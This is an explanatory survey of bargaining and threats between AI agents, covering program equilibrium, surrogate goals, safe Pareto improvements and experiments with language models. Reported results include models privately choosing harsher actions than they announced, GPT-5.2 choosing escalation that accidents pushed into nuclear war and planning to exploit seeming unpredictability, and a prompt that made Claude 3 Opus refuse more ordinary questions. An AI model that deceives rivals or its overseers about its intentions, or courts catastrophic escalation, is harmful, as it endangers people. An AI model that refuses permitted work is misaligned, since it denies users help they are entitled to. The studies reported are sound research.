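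At q = 0.5, an agent can secure 3.75 by trying to commit against a rival that also tries. Suppose the two programs use a shared random signal that lets only A try with probability 5/6 and otherwise lets neither try. A then expects 6.25 and B expects 3.75. If either agent submits a different program, the other tries to commit. B can't get more than 3.75 by submitting a different program, so this is also an equilibrium, as is the same arrangement with the roles reversed.

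If the programs can refuse any deal, the range of equilibrium splits is wider still. A's program could offer B 1 unit and refuse every other division, while B's program could accept 1 unit from that program and refuse to deal with any other program. Neither agent could gain by changing its program alone, since the talks would then fail. The split of 9 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, just as 5 to 5 is.

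### Disclosing private information on conditions

Agents whose programs read each other's code may still know little about each other's costs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to such cases. An agent's program can reveal private facts about the agent, with proof, only if the other agent's program will use them in an agreed way.

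In many settings, agents would unconditionally reveal how strong their positions are. Agents with strong positions gain by proving it, so rivals treat silence as a sign of weakness. But the proof may also expose something the agent wants to hide. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a country could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that its rival could attack. So the country keeps the inspectors out, the rival doubts its strength, and they may go to war.

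The same problem can arise in the example of fighting over 10 units, where A's cost is 1 and B's is either 1 or 4. If B's two possible costs are equally likely, A demands 9, and half of its demands lead to a fight. Suppose B can prove its cost by opening its records, but the records would also show A which of B's machines is vulnerable, and B would lose 2 units if A attacked that machine. A low-cost B gets 4 from a fight. If it opened its records, A would demand 6 and then attack, leaving B with 2, so B keeps them closed.

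Now suppose B's program opens the records only if A's program is bound to leave the machine alone and to demand 5.5 from a low-cost B or 8.5 from a high-cost one. There are no fights, and everyone gains:

| | Records closed | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A expects | 6.5 | 7 |
| Low-cost B gets | 4 | 4.5 |
| High-cost B gets | 1 | 1.5 |

A high-cost B would get 4.5 if it could pass as a low-cost one, but the records prevent this. In an earlier model by the economist Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types, so an agreement could work only if no type gained by imitating another. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need that restriction. They proved that any achievable outcome, including any that wastes nothing, can be an equilibrium if each type of each player expects at least what it could get when the others punish it. Players must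 also be able to withhold their information from a player that deviates, because some punishments depend on keeping that player uncertain.

B doesn't need conditional disclosure if it can prove its cost without revealing which machine is vulnerable, for example by having a trusted inspector report only the cost. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss when such partial disclosure is enough in an earlier version of the work, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022). They present their results as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and in 2023 they said that existing systems lacked these abilities.

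### Disagreeing about which program to use

These methods address both of Fearon's main explanations for war. Conditional programs can make an agent keep its side of a deal, and conditional disclosure can remove the uncertainty that leads to excessive demands. The methods can also stop two agents from both trying to commit when each would prefer that neither did. In every case, the agents have to adopt compatible programs.

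The folk theorems show that suitable pairs of programs exist, but not how two agents would come to choose the same pair. In the disclosure example, avoiding fights saves an average of 1 unit. A could adopt a program that captures the whole saving by demanding 6 from a low-cost B and 9 from a high-cost B. B could adopt one that requires terms giving B the whole saving. Each program would be part of an equilibrium if the other agent adopted its counterpart. If each agent instead adopts the program that favors it, the records stay closed and the agents may fight, even though both know how to avoid it.

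More sophisticated programs can still end up in conflict. DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove the other program would eventually accept, and otherwise fights for at least half. It would take all 10 units from a program that always gives in, and two copies of it would split the units evenly. But if it met a program that insisted on 5.1 units, they would fight over a tenth of a unit. Two programs that each require 60% would also conflict, just as two simple demands for 60% do.

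An agent might respond differently depending on how the clash arose. In a later edit to *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni added that a program could take into account whether the other agent had looked at it before committing to its own. If B saw that A's program required 5 and then chose one that required 6, B was probably trying to force A to give way. If B had no chance to look, the clash may be an accident, and A could respond more mildly. However, B might avoid looking in order to get the milder response.

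Agreeing on a standard before the agents are in conflict would help more. Developers could have their programs divide resources evenly whenever the two sides are in similar positions. That rule wouldn't settle the case in which B has no use for more than 6 units, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give different answers and each agent prefers a different one. If the developers can't agree on a standard, they might still agree to make conflict between their programs less destructive, which is the aim of safe Pareto improvements.

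## Answering a threat by conceding, refusing or deflecting it

An agent that shares no standard with its rival may have to answer a threat, and the policy it adopts beforehand can affect whether the rival makes one. Suppose again that A can shut down the network link it shares with B. A binds itself to do so unless B lets it have 8 of the 10 units. If B concedes, A gets 8 and B gets 2. If B refuses, the shutdown leaves A at −4 and B at −10. If A makes no threat, each gets 5.

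### How often B can concede without inviting threats

Let y be the probability that B concedes. Making the threat is worth 8y − 4(1 − y) = 12y − 4 to A, and leaving B alone is worth 5. A should therefore threaten only if y is above 0.75. This threshold is the threatener's counterpart to Ellsberg's critical risk, which is how likely punishment must be before the target should give in.

If B decides how to respond only after A threatens it, B always concedes, so A makes the threat and B ends with 2 units. But if A knows that B's program concedes only 70% of the time, A expects 4.4 units from threatening and so doesn't threaten, and B keeps 5 units without ever having to refuse.

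| How often B concedes | A expects from threatening | A's choice | B expects | B expects if A threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | Threatens | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 5.6 | Threatens | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 70% | 4.4 | Leaves B alone | 5 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | Leaves B alone | 5 | −4 |
| 0% | −4 | Leaves B alone | 5 | −10 |

Refusing 20% of the time is worse for B than never refusing, because A still threatens and sometimes carries out the threat. Below 75%, refusing more often doesn't deter A any further, and it leaves B worse off if A threatens anyway.

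The threshold depends on the size of the demand. A threat demanding x units is worth making only if y is above 9/(x + 4), which is 90% for a demand of 6 units, 75% for 8 and 64% for all 10. B can therefore concede more often to small demands than to large ones and still leave A no reason to make either. The threshold also depends on A's losses. If A lost nothing in the shutdown, a demand for 8 would be worth making whenever y was above 62.5%. B seldom knows these losses exactly, so it has to concede rarely enough to deter the least vulnerable rival it hopes to deter.

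A also has to know the policy and believe that B will keep to it. A can't learn from one encounter that B concedes 70% of the time, so B would need a long record or a program that A can inspect. A policy of never conceding is easier to state and check.

### The case for never giving in

Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, so a rival that expects only refusals has no reason to make one. A rule of never conceding deters any such rival, however small its losses would be, and the threatened agent doesn't need to estimate a threshold. The rule also denies threateners resources they could use to make further threats.

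Refusing a binding threat leaves B 12 units worse off than conceding. Two decision theories (accounts of how a rational agent should choose) still defend refusal. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it is in. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent evaluates what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular answer, including the effect on anyone who predicts that answer.

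Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer whose information would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim's response perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment, so a victim who would refuse never receives the demand.

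The argument doesn't require perfect prediction. Suppose A predicts B's response correctly with probability a, and threatens only when it predicts a concession. If B always concedes, its expected payoff is 5 − 3a. If B always refuses, its expected payoff is 5a − 10(1 − a) = 15a − 10. Refusing is better when a is above 5/6. At 90% accuracy, B expects 3.5 by refusing and 2.3 by conceding, but at 70% it expects 0.5 by refusing and 2.9 by conceding.

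Critics can accept that B should have committed in advance to refusing, but they object that once the threat has arrived, refusing can't prevent it and only adds to the damage. Defenders reply that rivals will choose to threaten an agent that reasons this way. The dispute matters less to a designer, who sets the policy before any threat arrives. On either view, the designer should choose refusal if rivals predict the agent's response well enough and act on their predictions.

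### Threateners who are not deterred

Some rivals do not respond this way. A program may follow a fixed instruction to threaten, misjudge B, or accept a loss now to build a reputation with others. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems describes a threat game with two equilibria that do not involve randomisation. In one, the threatener threatens and the target gives in, and in the other, the target would not give in and the threatener makes no threat. If each side plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, the target refuses the threat and the harm follows.

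Compared with peace, B loses 3 units per threat if it always concedes and 15 if it always refuses. Never conceding is therefore better than always conceding only if it cuts the number of threats by more than 80%. If B concedes 70% of the time, it loses 6.6 units per threat on average, so a cut of about 55% is enough. Partial refusal is the safer policy when B can't rule out rivals that ignore incentives.

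B might instead concede only to rivals it can't deter. Other rivals would then have a reason to pretend that B can't deter them either, much as ordinary agents imitate obstinate types.

Baumann also warns, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, that threateners may punish agents that commit to not giving in, to discourage such commitments, which make threateners worse off. The punishment would harm something the target actually values. Baumann thinks these commitments may be useful despite this risk.

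### Telling a threat from a price

An agent that refuses threats must also be able to recognise them, and Baumann considers it difficult to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides. Suppose A says that it will stop running the link unless B pays it 1 unit. This is a threat if A needs the link for its own work, but only a warning if the link costs A more to run than A gains from it. B hears the same words in both cases and may not know A's costs. If B refuses to pay when A is only giving a warning, B saves 1 unit but loses a link worth 10.

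Bargaining over the split has the same ambiguity. If A really has an offer of 6 units from another supplier and B refuses to match it because B thinks the demand is extortion, B loses the 4 units it could have had.

B could use a narrower rule and refuse only when A says it will damage something, not when A says it will decline a deal. That rule would be easier to apply, but it wouldn't protect B from a rival that rejects anything below 9 units.

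### When a refusal meets another commitment

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) treats a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment in itself. It sets aside the question of whether an agent using the theory has no need for commitments, as supporters sometimes say. On this view, B's refusal has the same weaknesses as A's threat. If A has bound itself before learning of B's policy, the two commitments conflict and the link goes down.

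A can also use updateless reasoning. If rivals never threaten agents that refuse, every target has a reason to refuse. A might therefore adopt a policy of making threats regardless of how it predicts its targets will respond, to try to make refusal too harmful for them. Each side then wants to fix its policy before the other does, which starts a commitment race.

An exception for rivals that are already bound would prevent the collision, but A could then get its way by binding itself first. DiGiovanni describes the same problem with demands. An agent could promise to withdraw a demand for 60% if it found that its rival's demand was incompatible, but it might keep the demand unconditional for fear that rivals would exploit the promise.

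### Deflecting a threat with a surrogate goal

Conceding and refusing both leave B's valuable link exposed. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that rivals will threaten something the principal doesn't mind losing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

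In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her goals to include a strong wish that nobody create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses, the only result is that the sphere is made.

In the dispute over capacity, suppose A can destroy 4 units' worth of its own computing credits. A would lose as much as it would from the shutdown, but B would not be harmed. B's operator makes its agent respond to a threat against the credits exactly as it would to a threat against the link, so the agent concedes to either 80% of the time.

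| | A gets | B gets if A threatens the link | B gets if A threatens the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's agent concedes | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B's agent refuses | −4 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 5.6 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

A expects the same payoff from either threat, but B no longer suffers the 10 units of damage when its agent refuses. B instead gets 0, because the talks have still failed. To give A a reason to switch, B's agent could respond just as strongly to the destruction of 3.9 units. A would then expect 5.62 from threatening the credits and 5.6 from threatening the link.

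The agent doesn't need to change its preferences in general. DiGiovanni calls a policy concession-equivalent if the agent is as likely to concede to the harmless threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. This comparison assumes that carrying out the harmless threat is as bad for the threatener as carrying out the other threat, or some fixed fraction as bad.

A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, since B still gives up 3 units each time its agent concedes. B can also have its agent concede less often. If the agent concedes to 70% of threats, A has no reason to threaten, and a rival that threatens anyway leaves B with 1.4 on average, compared with −1.6 without the surrogate goal.

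### What makes deflection work

The surrogate goal works only if A believes in it, and even a small doubt can require B to make the harmless threat much more attractive. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is pretending and that its agent would never concede to a threat against the credits. A then puts the chance that this threat succeeds at 76% instead of 80%, and does better to threaten the link. To make the two threats equally attractive, B's agent would have to respond to the destruction of only 2 units, half of what A would lose by carrying out the shutdown.

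After adopting a surrogate goal, an agent has a reason to hide it, because rivals that know about the goal can make threats against it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. A rival that can simulate the agent accurately might be able to check whether the agent has the goal.

The new goal must also not distort the agent's ordinary work. Baumann suggests choosing something that almost never occurs naturally, or a goal that takes effect only when someone makes a threat. The new goal should also be hard to threaten together with the original one. If the new goal is to prevent spheres from being made, for example, and larger spheres count as worse without limit, a threatener that wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

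Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. He explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that private information makes this difficult. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models cases where only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat.

For example, suppose some rivals would lose 3 by destroying the credits and others would lose 6, while all of them would lose 4 from the shutdown. The second group would keep threatening the link. B's agent could win them over by responding to the destruction of two thirds as many credits, since they would then lose only 4. But the first group would then lose only 2, and their threshold would fall from 75% to 70%, so a concession rate of 72% would no longer deter them.

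Once B's agent cares about the credits, it may want a second surrogate goal to protect them, and so on. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda warns that each new target has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, so a long series could leave the principal far worse off than a single surrogate goal would. Yudkowsky, who thought of surrogate goals independently, believed the idea failed because the modified agent would not want to keep its new goal. Baumann proposes committing the agent to keeping the goal, but he is not sure how to do this without blocking useful changes.

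### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a representative, who can send an army or only a political leader, and can demand the desert or leave it to the other country. If both representatives send armies to demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

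The governments don't know how their representatives would settle the matter, but they can still instruct the representatives to send only leaders and to treat a clash of leaders as if it were a war. The representatives then face the same strategic choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but no war follows if they clash. Each government makes its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, since an army would defeat a country that had sent only its leader.

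This can help A and B in the game of chicken. Suppose their operators arrange for other machines to do the customers' work if both agents hold. Each then gets 0 from a clash instead of −10, but the operators bind their agents to choose as though the payoff were still −10. In the random equilibrium, both agents hold 4% of the time, so each expects 4.8 instead of 4.4. If both were certain to hold, each would be better off by 10. If one were certain to yield, the arrangement would not change either agent's payoff. The operators can therefore agree to it without predicting how their agents will play.

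The operators could instead agree on an even split, but an operator that expected its agent to win 8 units would refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach avoids this problem by assuming that agents never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same strategic structure.

Other changes use a lottery. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory, but instead accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it had of winning the war. In the earlier example of a fight for all 10 units that costs each agent 1, a coin toss would be worth 5 to each agent on average, compared with 4 for fighting.

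Operators can even profit from the possibility that their agents will make mistakes. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes games in which the agents' moves have only the consequences that the players have agreed on. Suppose A and B play chicken this way, and their operators agree that if both agents hold, the operators will divide the units evenly and each pay 15 to an outsider, which leaves each at −10. The operators sell the right to this payment beforehand. A buyer who thinks there is a 4% chance that both agents will hold would pay up to 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, or 0.6 to each operator. The sale raises the operators' payoffs by the same amount in every outcome, so the agents' incentives stay the same. At that price, each operator expects 5 instead of 4.4.

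This scheme requires money that can substitute for the agents' losses. The buyer also must not influence the agents, and the agents must not learn from the price how their rival is likely to play.

### Keeping demands from rising

These gains disappear if the agents demand more because conflict has become less harmful. Suppose the agents in the game of chicken take into account that a clash would leave each of them with 0. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each holds firm with probability 0.6. They clash 36% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of only 3.2.

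| Arrangement | Chance that both hold | Each expects |
|---|---|---|
| A clash costs each agent 10 | 4% | 4.4 |
| A clash is harmless, but the agents act as if it were not | 4% | 4.8 |
| A clash is harmless and the agents take advantage of this | 36% | 3.2 |

Making conflict less destructive can therefore leave both sides worse off unless their demands stay the same. A surrogate goal likewise requires B's agent to refuse no more often than before. If the agent refuses more often because refusal no longer harms its principal, A has less reason to accept the arrangement and may go back to threatening the link.

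DiGiovanni distinguishes two definitions of unchanged demands. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival had not joined the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the rival would not join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it chose 60% only because it expected most rivals to join and would otherwise have demanded 50%.

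### Agreeing on which improvement to use

Agents may agree that a clash is wasteful but disagree about what should replace it, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Letting players pay each other made improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments can move the gains from one player to the other.

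DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults would clash, each program lists outcomes it would accept that both sides prefer to the clash. The programs then choose an outcome that appears on both lists, or follow their defaults if there is none.

Some researchers argue that each agent should always be willing to accept an outcome that gives both agents at least a certain minimum. An agent's minimum is the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the game of chicken, this minimum is 2 for each agent, so two agents that both insist on 8 would end with at least 2 each instead of −10.

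The offer removes the penalty for holding, though it looks safe because it gives a rival no more than the rival could have got by conceding. If B holds, A now gets 2 whether it yields or holds, and if B yields, A gets 8 by holding and 5 by yielding. A therefore never loses by holding, and neither does B. If both respond to this incentive, each ends with 2 instead of the 4.4 it could originally expect.

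The proof avoids this outcome by assuming that each agent is certain its rivals won't respond to its flexibility by bargaining in a way that hurts it. DiGiovanni later acknowledged that the published program makes its offer unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. A program could instead make the offer only if the rival's demand is no higher than it would have been otherwise. DiGiovanni thinks this fix is straightforward but has not confirmed it formally.

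### Questions the 2026 agenda leaves open

The proof also assumes that the agents commit independently of each other. In practice, one might announce its commitment first to influence the other. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument holds without this assumption, but says this needs further checking.

To check that a rival hasn't raised its demand, an agent has to verify what the rival would have done in a situation that never arose. A surrogate goal might make this unnecessary, because rivals could instead verify that the agent has the goal and makes its own decisions. But the agent may have to adopt the goal before making any other bargaining commitment. If it sets its demands before it has a stake in the harmless threats, it might set them too high. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary or participation independence is enough.

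Developers could rule out these methods by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. The rule guards against dangerous changes, but if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes testing whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent safe Pareto improvements. It also proposes a list of warning signs for developers.

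### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Every scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatened action affected neither the original goal nor the surrogate one.

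The researchers compared four ways to make a model treat the burning of money like an ordinary threat:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of the desired responses |
| Three steps | Detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and answers the translation, each in a separate conversation |
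| Three steps with trained translation | Does the same, but with a model trained for the translation step |

The researchers measured success by comparing how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat. They sampled 20 answers for each version of a scenario, squared the difference between the two rates and averaged the result across scenarios, with a correction for sampling error. A score of 0 means identical behaviour, and a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. A model that always refused both threats would also score well, so they wrote prompts that produced a mixture of concessions and refusals.

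Fine-tuning came closest to producing identical responses to ordinary threats and threats to burn money. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method has a built-in advantage because the model that gives the final answer sees only an ordinary threat. If detection and translation are correct, that model has no reason to respond differently. With a simple prompt, the model knows that burning money won't hurt the user, so it may be less inclined to give in. The explanation of surrogate goals may also lead it to write in the style of a game theory text.

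Fine-tuning teaches the desired response directly. Each training example paired a surrogate threat with an answer that a model had given to the matching ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues were surprised at how well this worked, because the answers never mentioned surrogate goals. They suggested that the similarity of the two threats helped. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

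The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed behaviour by about 9 points. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they did not. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

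These results come from models that were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The fine-tuning dates from two years earlier and covered only GPT-3.5. That model refused so many translation requests that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more reliably, which would narrow the gap between the methods.

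The scenarios were also simpler than most negotiations. Each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent, and the model could only give in or refuse. If B could also respond by building a second link, its operator would have to decide which response to a threat against A's credits would be equivalent. The threats came from written scenarios rather than live rivals, so the experiments did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

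## Testing how language-model agents make and answer threats

In the surrogate-goal experiments, models answered threats that researchers had written. Researchers have also put language models on both sides of a simulated conflict to study how they make their own threats and how they answer a rival that can react. Payne (2026) simulated a nuclear crisis this way in *AI Arms and Influence* and found that threats rarely made the other side back down. Several features of the simulation could have produced that result, so it needs checking against other experiments.

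### A simulated nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

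On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. They saw a description of each action but not the score Payne had given it. The scores ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Returning to the positions held before the crisis scored 0, all-out conventional war scored 100, nuclear warnings began at 125 and a limited nuclear strike scored 450.

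The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

Payne measured bluffing by recording each model's announcements separately from its actions. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements about 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude had usually announced the low-level actions it chose, but 60% of the time that it chose a high-level action, it had announced something milder. Grouping the results by action exaggerates this difference, because few announcements can be harsher than a very aggressive action.

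Payne concluded that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level and 18% of the actions scoring 450 or more. They de-escalated after 27% of the models' 285 explicit conditional threats. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or about 7%.

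### Did the threats work?

The 25% de-escalation rate after nuclear-level actions is hard to interpret because Payne's analysis of deterrence doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had just taken such an action. If that rate was 10%, the nuclear actions may have encouraged de-escalation, but if it was 40%, they may have discouraged it.

Even with that figure, the comparison could mislead, because models may take nuclear-level actions mostly when a crisis is already severe and the rival is unlikely to give way. A fair comparison would match turns by the rival's previous action, the territorial balance and the time remaining.

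The conditional threats are even harder to assess. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 in only about 280 turns, counting both sides of its game against itself. Since it threatened its rival on most turns, few turns without a threat are left for comparison. The record of states' threats isn't a fair comparison either, because those threats counted as successful when the target met a demand, not when it chose a milder action for one turn.

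For the most severe actions, Payne's main text gives a de-escalation rate of 18%, but a table in his appendix lists 4 de-escalations after 28 such actions, which is 14%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31%, so the data don't show that these actions worked less well than milder ones.

Payne counts every option from 450 upwards as nuclear use, including two, at 850 and 950, that only threaten an attack on cities. Claude often chose the 850 option and once described it as "staying below actual nuclear use." The 28 cases may therefore include both threats and attacks, which a study of threats needs to separate.

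In one passage Payne describes announcements as a way to communicate within a turn, but in another he says that the rival saw them only on the next turn. If the second description is right, a threat could not affect the rival's choice in the same turn. It could only affect later turns, when the rival had also seen what the threatener actually did.

The rules of Payne's simulation partly explain why the agents made no concessions. Any territory one side gained, the other lost, and an agent lost ground by choosing a milder action than its rival's. The instructions also discouraged concessions, for example by warning the leader in one scenario that allies would defect if it appeared weak. In the game of chicken, by contrast, each agent has a reason to yield because a crash leaves both at −10. A refusal to concede would be stronger evidence of a fixed habit if conceding had clearly been the better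 choice.

The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 often held back while it was losing territory, so it wasn't simply trying to gain as much as possible, yet it never made a symbolic concession. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than capitulation, or that the models acted as if any concession would ruin their reputation. The simulation's results are consistent with both explanations.

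Payne also claimed that conflict can accelerate when each side finds the other credible. His evidence is one game per model:

| Game | How credible each side found the other | Turns played | First nuclear-level action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against itself | High | 7 | Turn 4 |
| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | 40 | Turn 6 |
| Gemini against itself | Low | 9 | Turn 1 |

The Claude game fits the claim, but the GPT-5.2 game had the same credibility ratings and never went beyond nuclear warnings. The Gemini game had low credibility and reached the nuclear level first. The games also used different scenarios, and only Gemini's had a deadline. The three games show that credible rivals can escalate quickly, but not that credibility caused the escalation.

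### What deadlines change

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The difference was largest for GPT-5.2. Only the last two columns of the table include games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
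|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games but none of the four open-ended ones. If its wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance of this would be about 3%. Differences between opponents don't explain the change either, since against Claude alone it lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines. In one of those wins, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and reasoned that it had no later turn in which to recover, so it launched a limited nuclear strike.

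Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power. In one game with a deadline, the instructions told each side that its rival was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action." In another, they warned of the regime's destruction and advised the leader to consider every option. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to those instructions as much as to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, though he thinks each model's consistent behaviour across scenarios points to the deadline as the cause.

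*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) offers a cleaner test. Two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. Every game had a limit of 10 periods, which the agents knew in one version but not in the basic one. The payoffs were the same in both, so only the agents' knowledge differed. A third version added another agent, and a fourth let the agents exchange public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

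| Version | Games that ended in war, out of 80 | Wars that began in the first period | Wars with only one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown length | 52 | 51 | 25 |
| Known length | 80 | 60 | 28 |
| Third agent | 65 | 59 | 14 |
| Public messages | 34 | 33 | 27 |

When the agents knew how long the game would last, every game ended in war. This included all 20 of Claude Sonnet's games, although it never attacked in the basic version. Most of the wars in Chupilkin's experiment began immediately, and only one war in the games of known length began in the last period. In Payne's simulation, by contrast, half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline.

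The models' explanations of their choices often worked backward from the last round, as in Selten's chain-store puzzle. This reasoning depends on the payoffs, which were those of a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, an agent that expects its rival to hold firm does better by yielding, even in the last round. A known last round therefore needn't cause the same collapse in cooperation when A and B divide capacity.

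Knowing when the game will end doesn't always lead players into conflict, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 38 games with 25 models and told the models how many rounds each game would last. In the ten-round cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99% to 100% of the time in the first round and about 57% in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

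Two design differences might explain why Claude models behaved so differently in the two studies. In Chupilkin's game, one attack ended the game, so a cautious agent could not see how its rival behaved and then respond. Affonso's players could retaliate or rebuild trust in later rounds. Affonso also labeled the options with neutral letters, whereas Chupilkin called one of them "attack." An operator who sets deadlines for an automated agent therefore needs to test how they affect that agent in its own negotiations.

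### How often models choose the dangerous option

Three of Payne's games reached full-scale nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent attack. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose actions scoring 725 and 950, and accidents raised them to 1,000. GPT-5.2 did not decide to destroy cities in either game, but it chose actions that could lead there by accident. An agent takes a similar risk when it overloads a shared machine to pressure a rival.

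Such risks add up over many turns. Accidents occurred in 86% of Payne's games and sometimes affected later choices. GPT-5.2 once reasoned that an accidental escalation might make it look unpredictable to its rival, and that it could exploit this impression.

In an earlier wargame study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most of the models they tested escalated when leading invented countries, and that arms races in rare cases ended in nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead gave eight models single decisions, with no game to win. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

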